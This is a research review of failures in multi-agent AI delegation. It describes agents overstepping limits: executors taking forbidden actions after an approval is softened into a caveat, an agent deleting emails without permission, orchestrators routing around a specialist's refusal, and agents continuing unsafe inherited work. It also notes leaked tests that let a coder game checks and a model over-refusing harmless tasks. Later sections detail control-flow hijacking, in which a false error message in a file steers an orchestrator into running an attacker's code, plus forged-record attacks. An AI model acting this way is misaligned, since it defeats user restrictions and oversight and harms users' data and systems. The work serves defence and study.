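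A program scores the written briefs by looking for distinctive phrases from each fragment. Its scores matched human labels in 99.4% of 716 test cases, although Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it can penalise a good paraphrase. A strict pass requires every role to have exactly the right fragments. Across 33 models and both formats, the average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate, at 62.0%, and the newer GPT-5.6 models scored 42.7% or less.

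These rates make the models look worse than they are. The optimization scenario has five roles and 12 fragments, so it involves 60 yes-or-no decisions. A model that got each one right 99% of the time, independently, would pass only about 55% of the time. The separate rates for missing and leaked information are more useful. These are from the format in which models list the fragments:

| Model | Strict pass | Needed fragments missing | Leaks per scenario | Of these, the distractor |
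|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 3.8% | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 4.4% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 4.2% | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 36.2% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A leak is a fragment reaching a role that doesn't need it, so a fragment that reaches three such roles counts as three leaks. All 33 models averaged 2.18 leaks per scenario, which Sun and colleagues report as 217.9%. Gemini leaked least of these four but left out more than a third of what the specialists needed. Claude's leaks were almost all harmless formatting advice, while nearly all of GPT-5.5's were information meant for another role.

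That second kind can do damage. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an orchestrator passes a reviewer's private tests to the coder, which can then write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Models also mixed up which role owned which file. In one layout with separate planning and coding teams, they sent one handoff instruction to a wrong role 23.7% of the time and the other 26.6% of the time.

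Missing background is harder to notice. A brief can tell a code reviewer what to review, how to score it and what to report, but omit the context needed to judge whether the code solves the right problem. Sun and colleagues call such a brief clean-looking. Depending on the layout, models omitted the shared background for 12.1% to 38.7% of working roles and 17.3% to 44.9% of reviewers. They omitted it more often for reviewers in nine of the ten layouts. A team relies on its reviewers to catch errors, but a reviewer without the background can do little more than check for consistency, like the one that approved the false Boeing figure.

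*PerspectiveGap* has two limitations that affect what we can conclude from these numbers. The researchers decided among themselves what each role needs, and they tested only the briefs, without running any specialists on them.

### What specialists do with a bad brief

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) traced how one missing detail affected the finished software. They had models build software agents for business tasks. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated client, then delegated the programming to a subagent that saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. On three of the tasks, the finished software would receive documents in a field called "file_data" and had to use that exact name.

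In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on. Of these 29 builds, 24 came from the 42 builds for a task that involved checking documents such as contracts against company policy. In one brief, the orchestrator described the document text only as "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed three other field names, so the finished program never read the contracts it was supposed to review. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, and someone who saw only that score would think the program was a mediocre reviewer, not that it couldn't read the documents.

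On that task, builds where the name was missing averaged 0.18, against 0.44 for the rest. Part of the gap is probably due to differences between the models, since Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name and weaker models lost it most often. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file, so the subagent won't depend on the orchestrator's paraphrase. When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in their makers' coding tools, where the agent could read the specification directly, none of their programs failed to read the attachments.

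Some incomplete briefs at least cause visible failures. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes specialists that asked for clarification or stalled because the brief lacked something they needed. The programming subagent did neither, because it could guess the missing information and continue.

An orchestrator can also add a false detail to the request it delegates. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web with an orchestrator that delegated each search, using questions about simple facts such as the release years of books. One question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez that was too recent for GPT-5 to know. As orchestrator, GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to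 the user's question.

The sequence of events wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because a successful search for a song looks the same as a successful search for a novel. The subagent's answer was also true, so checking it against the brief wouldn't have helped. Only a comparison with the user's original request could have exposed the error.

Contrary evidence doesn't always correct a false brief either. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 instructed a subagent to find the year of a film. The subagent's search results contained evidence of the book three times, but it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted that answer.

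These additions often help when the model knows the subject. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work it was looking for, it was right 93% of the time for older books but 6% of the time for books published after its training data ended. Across all four models and four sets of questions, the single agent's accuracy was 77% on older facts and 75% on newer ones. With compulsory delegation, accuracy fell from 77% to 66%. False additions explain only part of that fall, because orchestrators also didn't see failed page visits that their subagents left out of their reports.

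Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling subagents to report pages they couldn't open. On questions about economic growth, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below the single agent's 89%, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%. They didn't test a ban on adding details to briefs and doubt it would work, because an added author's name sometimes helped a subagent find the right book. Sending the user's exact words with the brief might keep that benefit and let the subagent notice a mismatch. For a larger task, though, it could also give a specialist information meant for someone else.

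## A missing approval that turns into a caveat

An orchestrator can leave a requirement out of a brief altogether. It can also keep the requirement but word it so that it no longer stops anyone, which is the failure that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, set out to measure. (*PerspectiveGap* is a separate paper, though its first author is also named Sun.)

Suppose an employee asks a team of agents to send a customer file to an outside vendor by five o'clock. A reviewing agent finds that the approval on record covers a different file, so nobody may send this one until the data protection officer approves it. The team could send a redacted copy in the meantime. Another agent writes instructions for the executor, the agent that will carry out the job, and describes the missing approval as an outstanding formality. The executor sees a deadline and what looks like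 a minor outstanding item, so it asks the mail system to send the file.

The write-up contains no false figures and, like the review, notes that the approval is still outstanding. But it presents the approval as background information, whereas the review had made it a condition for sending the file.

### The four fields of a blocker

Sun and colleagues call a requirement like this a blocker and describe it with four fields. The stop status marks the issue as a reason not to act. The prerequisite is whatever has to happen first, the owner is the person or role who can settle it, and the fallback is something safe to do meanwhile. In the invented example, the fields change like this:

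| Field | Reviewer's finding | Handoff record |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send the file | A formality |
| Prerequisite | This file needs its own approval | Approval still open |
| Owner | Data protection officer | Nobody named |
| Fallback | Send the redacted copy | Missing |

The record still mentions the prerequisite but no longer presents it as a requirement, so an executor could read every word and reasonably conclude that it may go ahead. Ordinary tests of summaries can miss this change because they check whether the source supports each statement. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses a broader term, *constraint drift*, for safety rules that lose their force anywhere in a run, including in memory and tool use. Sun and colleagues focus on the rewriting of one established blocker.

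### What happened in 1,296 episodes

Each episode used a synthetic office task, such as exporting customer data or changing audit logs, with a business goal, a policy limit, a valid blocker, a safe fallback and a short list of possible actions. A reviewer with the full task identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 episodes, so reviewer error can't explain the later failures. A model then wrote the handoff record under one of 14 conditions, and an executor that saw only this record chose an action.

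The experiment's two main measures are the shares of all episodes in a condition that have a weakened record and that have a forbidden action. A record counts as weakened if it no longer makes the action depend on resolving the blocker and shows some positive sign of this, such as presenting the blocker as a caveat, putting it off or dropping the fallback. An episode has a forbidden action if the executor chooses an action that the blocker rules out.

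Four control conditions passed the blocker on directly, and the others changed how it reached the executor. In ownership deferral, the approval was left for someone later in the chain to settle, so the record often included a later check that nobody owned. In multihop compression, the blocker was repeatedly shortened. In one of the paper's examples, a ticket is cloned from an older one whose approval doesn't transfer, but the executor gets a summary with an instruction to use the existing approval. Other conditions introduced a deadline, a similar past case or repeated assurances of low risk.

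The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates. It gives the number of forbidden actions for every 100 weakened records.

| Condition | Episodes | Weakened record | Forbidden action | Forbidden per 100 weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed directly (four controls) | 336 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| *Single handoff* | | | | |
| Deadline | 120 | 34.2% | 28.3% | 83 |
| Ownership summary | 120 | 34.2% | 30.8% | 90 |
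| Apparent consensus | 120 | 35.0% | 25.0% | 71 |
| Ownership deferral | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% | 79 |
| Past case as precedent | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% | 63 |
| *Longer sequence* | | | | |
| Multihop compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% | 33 |
| Blocker added to an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% | 45 |
| Repeated low-risk framing | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% | 44 |
| Structured summary | 72 | 27.8% | 0.0% | 0 |
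| Restart from a structured state | 72 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 3 |

Multihop compression weakened the most records, but ownership deferral led to forbidden actions nearly twice as often. This is partly because a record that loses the fallback but keeps the stop status counts as weakened, yet an executor that reads it may well refuse to act. That probably explains why structured summaries led to no forbidden actions even though more than a quarter of them were weakened.

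The kind of damage matters too. Ownership deferral leaves the decision to the executor, which gives it a reason to think it is allowed to approve the action itself. Multihop compression removed the stop status from 86.1% of records and the owner from 88.9%, but the fallback from only 54.2%, so nearly half the records still included a safe action for the executor. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

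In the last column, all five single-handoff conditions produced 63 or more forbidden actions per 100 weakened records, and none of the longer sequences produced more than 45. The reversal may therefore have as much to do with differences between the two set-ups as with ownership and compression. The scoring rules also differed slightly, and each condition was designed to be compared with its own control, not with conditions from the other group.

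In a separate test of compression, with 48 episodes at each level, a light summary weakened 25.0% of records and caused no forbidden actions. A normal handoff summary weakened every record, and the executor took the forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes. With still shorter summaries, this rose to 83.3% and then dipped to 79.2%. So the 31.9% for multihop compression doesn't hold for compression in general. The difference between light and normal summaries is more useful to a designer, because a few more words in the record were apparently enough to keep the executor from taking the forbidden action.

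### Repairing the record or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then tested two kinds of remedy on 64 records produced by the handoffs, nearly all of them weakened. One restored missing fields in the record. The other left the record alone and changed what the executor had to do before acting. They ran each record through two versions of the executor, for 128 runs per remedy.

| Remedy | Records that still bind | Forbidden action |
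|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Executor checks for visible authorization | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| System requires visible authorization | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Permission lookup | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Human approval | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The checks prevented nearly all the forbidden actions but didn't change the records. In the customer file example, a permission lookup would stop the executor from sending the file, but the approval would still be recorded as a formality. Another agent might rely on that record and tell the vendor that the file is on its way, or pass the record to an executor that has no such check.

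One test restored the fields one at a time, with one run for each of the 64 records. Without repairs, the executor took a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Restoring only the stop status cut that rate to zero. Restoring only the prerequisite left it at 73.4%, so in almost three quarters of runs the executor was given the missing condition and went ahead anyway. The stop status seems to have the largest immediate effect, although Sun and colleagues consider their data too imprecise to rank the fields. The other fields have uses that the forbidden-action rate doesn't measure. Without an owner, for instance, the executor may stop but have no record of whom to ask.

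The restored fields came from the task's own answer key, much like the reference data in Singh and Pawar's financial reports. In a working system, a model has to extract these fields and can get them wrong. The structured summaries are a better guide to how well that would work. Of these summaries, 27.8% were still weakened, though none led to a forbidden action.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked at extraction errors more directly. In its system, the orchestrator lists each of the user's requirements as an exact quotation and a rule that a program can check. The software signs the list cryptographically, so that later changes are detectable, and tests the final decision against it. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the orchestrator's list with a correct one removed all the remaining violations, so they had come from the extraction. Signing can't correct such errors. If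 the orchestrator has already turned a "must" into a "maybe", the signature only protects the "maybe" from later changes. With two other models and no attacker present, violations occurred in more runs with the signed lists than with an ordinary structured handoff (11.1% against 2.8% for one model and 16.7% against 8.3% for the other).

### How much the design builds in

The executor in the main experiment treated the record as authoritative and did not treat a caveat as a reason to stop, a policy Sun and colleagues call default-allow execution. An executor that reads "approval is a formality" and sends the file is therefore following its designers' instructions.

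In the repair experiment, the records stayed the same, but asking the executor to look for visible authorization lowered forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. Nearly all of the forbidden actions in that test therefore depended on the executor's policy as well as on the damaged record. The policy is plausible, since a business that wants work done will often tell its agents not to stop for every reservation. But the 60.8% rate for ownership deferral applies to executors with this policy, and we can't infer from it how often executors in general would send the file.

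The policy also affected the models unequally. GPT-5.4-mini produced weakened records in 22.7% of its 216 episodes but never took a forbidden action. Two configurations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without extended reasoning, took 219 of the 272 forbidden actions in the main experiment, or 81%. Assuming every model ran each condition equally often, DeepSeek took the forbidden action in about 68% of episodes outside the controls, while the other four models averaged about 8%. The percentages for each condition are averages across all these models, so a team using only one of them would probably see a much higher or lower rate.

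The weakened-record measure doesn't depend on the executor's policy, so it is better evidence about the handoff. But the ownership deferral condition puts the decision off until later, and the scoring counts this as weakening, so the 76.7% partly measures how often the writer accepted the framing it was given. Multihop compression is a cleaner test because it asks for a shorter text without asking for a weaker requirement.

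The scoring looks fairly sound. In an audit with no human judges, five other models judged 240 records without being told which condition each came from. By majority vote, they found weakening in 1.6% of the direct or structured records and 90.5% of the rest. But they agreed with the automatic scorer about the owner field in only 65% of cases, so the figures for lost owners are less reliable than the overall ones.

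Every task also contained a valid blocker, so an executor that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show how much legitimate work an authorization check would block. When Chen and colleagues tried a stricter check on the extracted requirements, it refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

### Lost restrictions without a default-allow rule

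Other experiments suggest that restrictions also get lost in more ordinary work. Some involve compaction, in which software replaces an agent's long history with a summary so that the agent can continue. In effect, the agent hands the job to a later version of itself.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user gave permission. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the restriction (about 37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In a broader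 set of tests, a separate component extracted the user's restrictions and appended them to the summary, and more than 90% of them survived.

Summaries appear to lose restrictions more often than other parts of a request. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from 44 real user sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. A summary written to help an agent continue naturally favours the goal and the next step, and the agent can take that step without knowing what it was supposed to leave alone.

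For privacy rules, the damage was milder than in Sun and colleagues' compression tests. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) scored how well handoff summaries preserved phrases that limited the use of a fact, such as "for the scheduler only". On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries without a length limit averaged about 0.80 and those limited to 25 words about 0.57, while the facts survived almost intact. A weakened phrase still earned 0.35, so these averages are not the share of rules that survived intact.

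The same paper offers good evidence that the wording of a restriction matters even when it reaches the receiving agent. With vague phrases like "use discretion", the agent disclosed the private information in 73% of cases for GPT-5-mini, 50% for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 38% for Qwen3-32B. With explicit restrictions, the rate was below 15% for all three. A list of who may see each fact reduced disclosures to 0 of 48 for both models that received it. Like the signed requirements, such a list only helps if its contents are right, since a deliberately corrupted one brought disclosures back up to 44 of 48.

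Here too, the loss depends heavily on the model. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), 56% to 85% of policy facts were lost when a compliance task was split between an orchestrator and subagents using a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 3% to 6% were lost with GPT-4.1-mini.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the problem leads to unauthorized actions, using 600 office tasks with no attacker. In one, the agents have to check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but may not issue any payment before the user approves, although they have the tools to do so. Teams with a central hierarchy took an action the user had reserved in 2.7% to 19.8% of tasks, while a single agent with the same tools did so in 1% or less. These rates are far below the 60.8% for ownership deferral and are probably a better guide to ordinary delegation, although these tasks are also synthetic.

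### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

In the cases so far, the executor acted on a record that no longer showed the reason to stop. An agent may also receive a history that still shows this reason, but in which another agent has already decided to go ahead. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 simulated tasks in areas such as refunds, medical email and software releases.

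In each task, an agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, which reveal that policy prohibits the harmful action. It can then take that action or use another tool to finish the task safely. To generate unsafe histories, Wu and colleagues gave harmful requests to a version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals. The model made both inspections and prepared the harmful tool call, and the researchers saved the history just before that call ran. They then gave this history to the agent under test as its own earlier work and told it to continue. They counted harm only if this agent carried out the prohibited action itself.

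They compared this with a normal task and with a direct request for the same harmful action, without any history.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe history | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

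Harm rose from 0–5% on normal tasks to 40–95% with the unsafe history, but the history also introduces a harmful goal, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inherited work. Direct requests are a better baseline. Qwen obeyed 90% of them, so the history can explain little of its 95% harm rate with the history. The history made a large difference for the other three models, and an operator who had tested GLM-5.3 only with direct requests would have badly underestimated the risk.

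The prepared tool call seems to matter a great deal. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories off at about 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of 60 runs, and in all six the shortened history still included a complete tool call. DeepSeek caused harm in 85% of runs with the full history and in none with a shortened one. This isn't evidence of caution, because with the shortened histories it never completed the task safely and either ran out of time or left the matter unresolved. The results do give designers a reason to pass on an agent's findings without its pending actions, so that the recipient has to decide the next step itself, though nobody has tested whether that would help.

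The benchmark is so small that a single task changes a rate by five points, and each model ran each task only once per condition. Qwen's increase comes from two tasks that became harmful and one that became safe, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek's increase is more convincing, since nine tasks became harmful and none became safe. The 0% rates on normal tasks are also uncertain, because a model with no failures in 20 tries could have a true failure rate of almost 14%.

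All the histories were synthetic and came from one modified model. The experiment also covers only one handoff, so it can't show that unsafe work would spread from agent to agent. It isn't purely a test of trust between agents either, because the harmful request was in the history and the new instruction was to continue. A recipient could have gone ahead because it interpreted the action as what the user wanted, rather than because it deferred to another agent's plan.

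Agents have also taken up each other's work outside such tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that agents accepted assignments from a coordinating agent and often passed parts of them to other agents.

Wu and colleagues recommend that a recipient get fresh authorization for any action that changes something, no matter how far the previous agent had got. They didn't test this, but Xu and colleagues tried a similar check on their office tasks, in which the system compared each action with the user's original request before making the tool call. Unauthorized actions fell for every model configuration, and task completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Reducing permissions at each handoff worked less well because it blocked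 required steps, lowering completion by up to 36.3 percentage points.

When a handoff has dropped a restriction set by the user, as in the vendor payments case, the system should check the action against the original request. That wouldn't have helped in RogueHandoff-20, where the original request was harmful. There, the system would have to check the action against the organisation's policy, taken from a source other than the inherited history.

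## A malicious file that steers the orchestrator

In Mazhar and colleagues' example, a misread spreadsheet produced absurd figures, and the coordinator sensibly changed its plan and called on other agents for help. An attacker can deliberately trigger the same reaction. In Triedman and colleagues' control-flow hijacking attack, a file or web page contains a false status message, and the orchestrator responds by calling an agent that the task never needed. In their tests, this could end with the system running the attacker's code.

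### From a false error to a different agent

Suppose a user asks a team of agents to summarise a document. One specialist, a file reader, can open files and report their contents. Another, a code runner, can execute programs on the user's computer. Normally the orchestrator gets the contents from the file reader and writes the summary without calling the code runner.

Now suppose an attacker wrote the document, and part of its text imitates an error report. The reader opens the file without difficulty and passes on what it found. The orchestrator sees only this message from its own specialist. The message seems to describe a failed step and a way around it, so the orchestrator calls an agent that can try the workaround. If that agent is the code runner and the file also contains a program, the attacker's program runs on the user's computer.

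The orchestrator mistakes part of the document's content for coordination data because both arrive as text in the same report. Nothing marks where the reader agent's account of its own work ends and the document begins.

Ordinary prompt injection gives instructions to the agent that reads the text, so the damage depends on that agent's own tools, which for a file reader are fairly harmless. The false error gives the orchestrator a reason to call another agent, without instructing the file reader to do anything. The orchestrator then writes the harmful instruction itself, which makes it a confused deputy. Restricting the file reader's tools therefore provides little protection, because the attacker can use any agent that a plausible error could lead the orchestrator to call.

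Triedman and colleagues express this formally by treating a run as a sequence of agent actions. In simplified notation, a normal run is

a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, aₖ₊₁, …, aₙ

If an agent reads the hostile file at step k, the run becomes

a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, bₖ₊₁, …, bₘ

The attack leaves the first k actions alone and replaces the rest with a sequence that may be longer or shorter than the original. The text at step k only has to make the new actions look like a reasonable way to continue, so the attacker doesn't have to control any agent.

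Each action can be defensible by itself. The reader reported what it read, the orchestrator tried to recover from a failure, and the code runner did what the orchestrator asked. The harm comes from the sequence, which no agent is responsible for checking. Testing each agent separately could easily miss the problem.

### Tests on three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues attacked teams built with AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three software frameworks for running several agents together. Among AutoGen's orchestrators, the round-robin version runs the agents in a fixed order, and Selector uses a model to pick the next agent at each step. A third, Magentic-One, also uses a model to pick, but it keeps a task ledger and rewrites its plan when progress stalls.

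The models were from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation. The baselines were direct and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker openly requests the harmful action instead of presenting it as the solution to a problem.

Averaged across models, attacks using hostile web pages succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials. With GPT-4o, the system ran malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. The averages are approximate, since those printed in the paper are lower than the simple means of most of the results they summarise.

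The attack also worked when the individual agents resisted both baselines. This matters more to developers than the exact rates, because a team of agents could pass the usual injection tests and still run the attacker's code.

### When a specialist refuses

In some runs, a specialist refused to perform the harmful action, but the system completed it anyway. An orchestrator's job is to finish the task, so it can treat a refusal as just another failed step and look for a way around it. It may give the work to a different agent or describe it differently, and the new brief might not mention the refusal or the reason for it.

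This resembles the case of the missing approval, which turned into a caveat when the handoff record softened the wording. But a refusal can reach the orchestrator word for word and still have no effect, because nothing in the system makes one agent's refusal binding on the others.

A designer could use ordinary software to block other agents from taking over a refused action until a person has reviewed it. This would delay some legitimate work, because models also refuse harmless requests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in their benchmark. They suspect that the model recognised features of a well-known security test, so its refusal rate may be lower in ordinary use.

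### Replications on newer models

*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reproduced the attack in another framework, Google's Agent Development Kit. The test system had an orchestrator, a web-surfing agent and a code-execution agent. In the basic demonstration, the web agent reads a hostile page and passes work straight to the code agent. In another, the first page only plants a false user preference in the web agent's memory, and the hijack happens later, when the agent visits a different page. The demonstrations show the weakness isn't specific to the original three frameworks, but they don't include success rates.

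Trail of Bits also wrote that more capable models show higher attack rates. Later results don't follow a simple trend. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks per model on teams with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had a rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks, so it may also have been bad at doing what the attacker wanted.

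The attack goals came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that a stronger attacker who adapts to the model could still succeed.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested an attack designed for teams, which did better. The target was Crew AI, and the attacker controlled only web pages. The attack first gets the agents to reveal the roles in the team, then uses those roles to make the agents pass a task back and forth until the job fails. It has no effect on a single agent with the same tools. Against teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it succeeded 80% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it, detecting the attack 92% of the time. The attack causes a denial of service, which is much milder than running malicious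 code, but it also works by influencing which agent runs next.

Wang and Mannby's *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tests attacks that only change an agent's answer. Wang and Mannby planted forged records among genuine files and had Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, answer questions from them. Explicit instructions to the model reading the files failed wherever they tried them, but forgeries that merely looked like records often worked. One set of forgeries misled Claude Opus 5 in 1 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, in 75 when it delegated the reading to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and in none when it delegated to another Opus 5.

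Haiku's summaries often omitted the sign of forgery, which was that the forged record lacked a reference line found in genuine ones. The final answer was wrong in 21 of the 96 runs where the summary kept this warning and in 54 of the 84 where it didn't. This suggests that the summary is part of the problem, though the difference didn't clearly hold for a second kind of forgery.

Wang and Mannby's conclusion that a system is about as safe as its weakest agent overstates how safe the strong agents are. When the models read the files themselves, another forgery, a notice claiming to correct the genuine record, misled Opus 5 in 31 of 180 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 172.

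*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2025 tests, with attacks on Magentic-One running on current models. In the experiment, the file-reading agent is malicious and adds the attacker's text to every reply. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 533 of 820 attacks succeeded (65.0%). The rate was 83% when the attacker wanted another agent to run a planted script that sends the user's files elsewhere.

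This attacker is stronger than one who can only write a file. A malicious file has to pass through an uncompromised agent, which may leave out the false message or recognise it as part of the document. The 83% therefore measures how an orchestrator treats a bad report once it arrives, not how often a file could produce one. Taken with Wang and Mannby's results, it suggests that newer models have become much better at ignoring instructions from untrusted sources, but that orchestrators still tend to accept what their own specialists report.

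### A graph of permitted calls

If a model can't reliably tell a false error from a real one, software outside the model can limit what it does in response to either. Trail of Bits recommended recording where each input came from as it moves through the system and blocking any sequence of calls that shouldn't occur. It argued that a language model shouldn't make this check because an attacker can mislead that model too.

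*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that attacks can get past existing defences and introduces a new one, ControlValve. As Mallick and colleagues describe it, ControlValve reads the user's task before any agent starts work and draws up a graph of which agents may be called and in what order. Each permitted call also has rules, written by a language model, about what the instruction may contain, where its information may come from and whether the call makes sense at that point. The orchestrator can make a call only if it fits both the graph and the rules. Otherwise it has to choose another agent that the graph allows.

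The underlying idea is control-flow integrity, an established principle in computer security. For agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues define it as confining a run to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A hostile file can't add a call to the plan, because the plan is made before an agent opens the file.

In the accounts department, a graph for paying one invoice might allow one call to the document reader followed by one to the payments agent. It would block a second call for the attacker's extra payment. But if the orchestrator put both payments into a single brief, the graph would allow it, because the right agent would be running at the right time. Catching this requires a rule about what the call may request, such as one that lets the payments agent pay only the supplier the employee named.

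### How much the graph and the rules help

Mallick and colleagues tested ControlValve using its original code, once with the rules and once with only the graph. They ran 820 attacks for each combination of system and model, and separately measured how many tasks the agent teams completed without an attacker.

| Model | Measure | No defence | Graph only | Graph and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeeded | 65.0% | 57.8% | 30.2% |
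| | Tasks completed | 91.4% | 75.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Attacks that succeeded | 52.2% | 40.9% | 19.6% |
| | Tasks completed | 78.6% | 68.6% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attacks that succeeded | 49.9% | 39.8% | 21.3% |
| | Tasks completed | 84.3% | 55.7% | 54.3% |

The full defence more than halved successful attacks on every model, and most of the reduction came from adding the rules. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the graph alone reduced successful attacks from 533 to 474, and adding the rules reduced them to 248.

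The averages hide large differences between the attacker's aims. These are some of the success rates on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Attacker's aim | No defence | Graph only | Graph and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a script that sends files out | 83% | 76% | 1% |
| Run a script that encrypts files | 84% | 64% | 0% |
| Drop data from a database | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| Replace the user's task | 86% | 89% | 61% |
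| Make the team skip a needed agent | 54% | 76% | 80% |

The full defence was almost perfect in the first two rows, which are closest to the original attack. The graph alone did little, probably because many of these tasks needed an agent that can run code, so the call to that agent was legitimate and only the instruction was wrong.

In the last row, the result was worse with the defence than without it. ControlValve's rules apply to the calls that the orchestrator makes, so when a false report leads the orchestrator to leave out an agent, there is no call to check. In the accounts department, the rules could stop an extra payment but not a false report that the invoice needs no fraud check. In principle, a graph could list the calls that must happen before the task can end, as well as those that are allowed.

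Another gap appears when an attack changes what happens inside a permitted call. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues on GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database held an injected instruction to also email the data to an outside address. Each of the three agents had its own protection that kept tool results out of its planning. The orchestrator called the database agent and then the notification agent, as it would have without the attack. But it put the summary, including the injected instruction, in the notification agent's brief. That agent treated the whole brief as coming from its user, so it sent the email too.

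Checking this run against a graph that lists only agents would have revealed nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the graph would also have to list the tools each agent may use, or include a rule limiting where the notification agent can send the summary.

### The cost in flexibility

ControlValve's protection greatly reduced the share of tasks completed, for example from 78.6% to 34.3% on GPT-5.6 Terra. Mallick and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the rules, which fits the results for the two GPT-5.6 models. But on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the graph alone accounted for 28.6 of the 30 percentage points lost.

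Two tasks in their benchmark show why this happens. In one, the team has to extract fields from 12 PDF invoices, but the usual document reader is broken. In the other, it has to calculate an average from a script's output, but the names it needs are on a web page the request didn't mention. A flexible orchestrator reads the error or notices the missing names and calls another agent. ControlValve may reject that call because nothing in the user's request suggested it would be needed. On tasks where the required agents or steps became clear only during the work, the team on Terra completed 28% with ControlValve and 76% without it.

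The broken reader's real error message and the hijacker's fake one contain the same request to the orchestrator. A defence that makes the orchestrator ignore all such messages also makes it miss real errors.

Many users would probably see smaller losses than these. All 14 tasks contain an obstacle that nobody could foresee from the request, which is the hardest case for a plan fixed in advance. An accounts department that processes similar invoices every day could write its graph from experience and would seldom need a call outside it. Mallick and colleagues also designed the benchmark to evaluate their own competing system, which keeps agents' free text away from the planner.

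Loosening the graph brings back some of the risk. Mallick and colleagues point out that a graph including every agent that might be needed would permit almost anything. If the system instead drew a new graph whenever it met an obstacle, using what the agents had reported so far, the attacker's text would help decide which calls are allowed.

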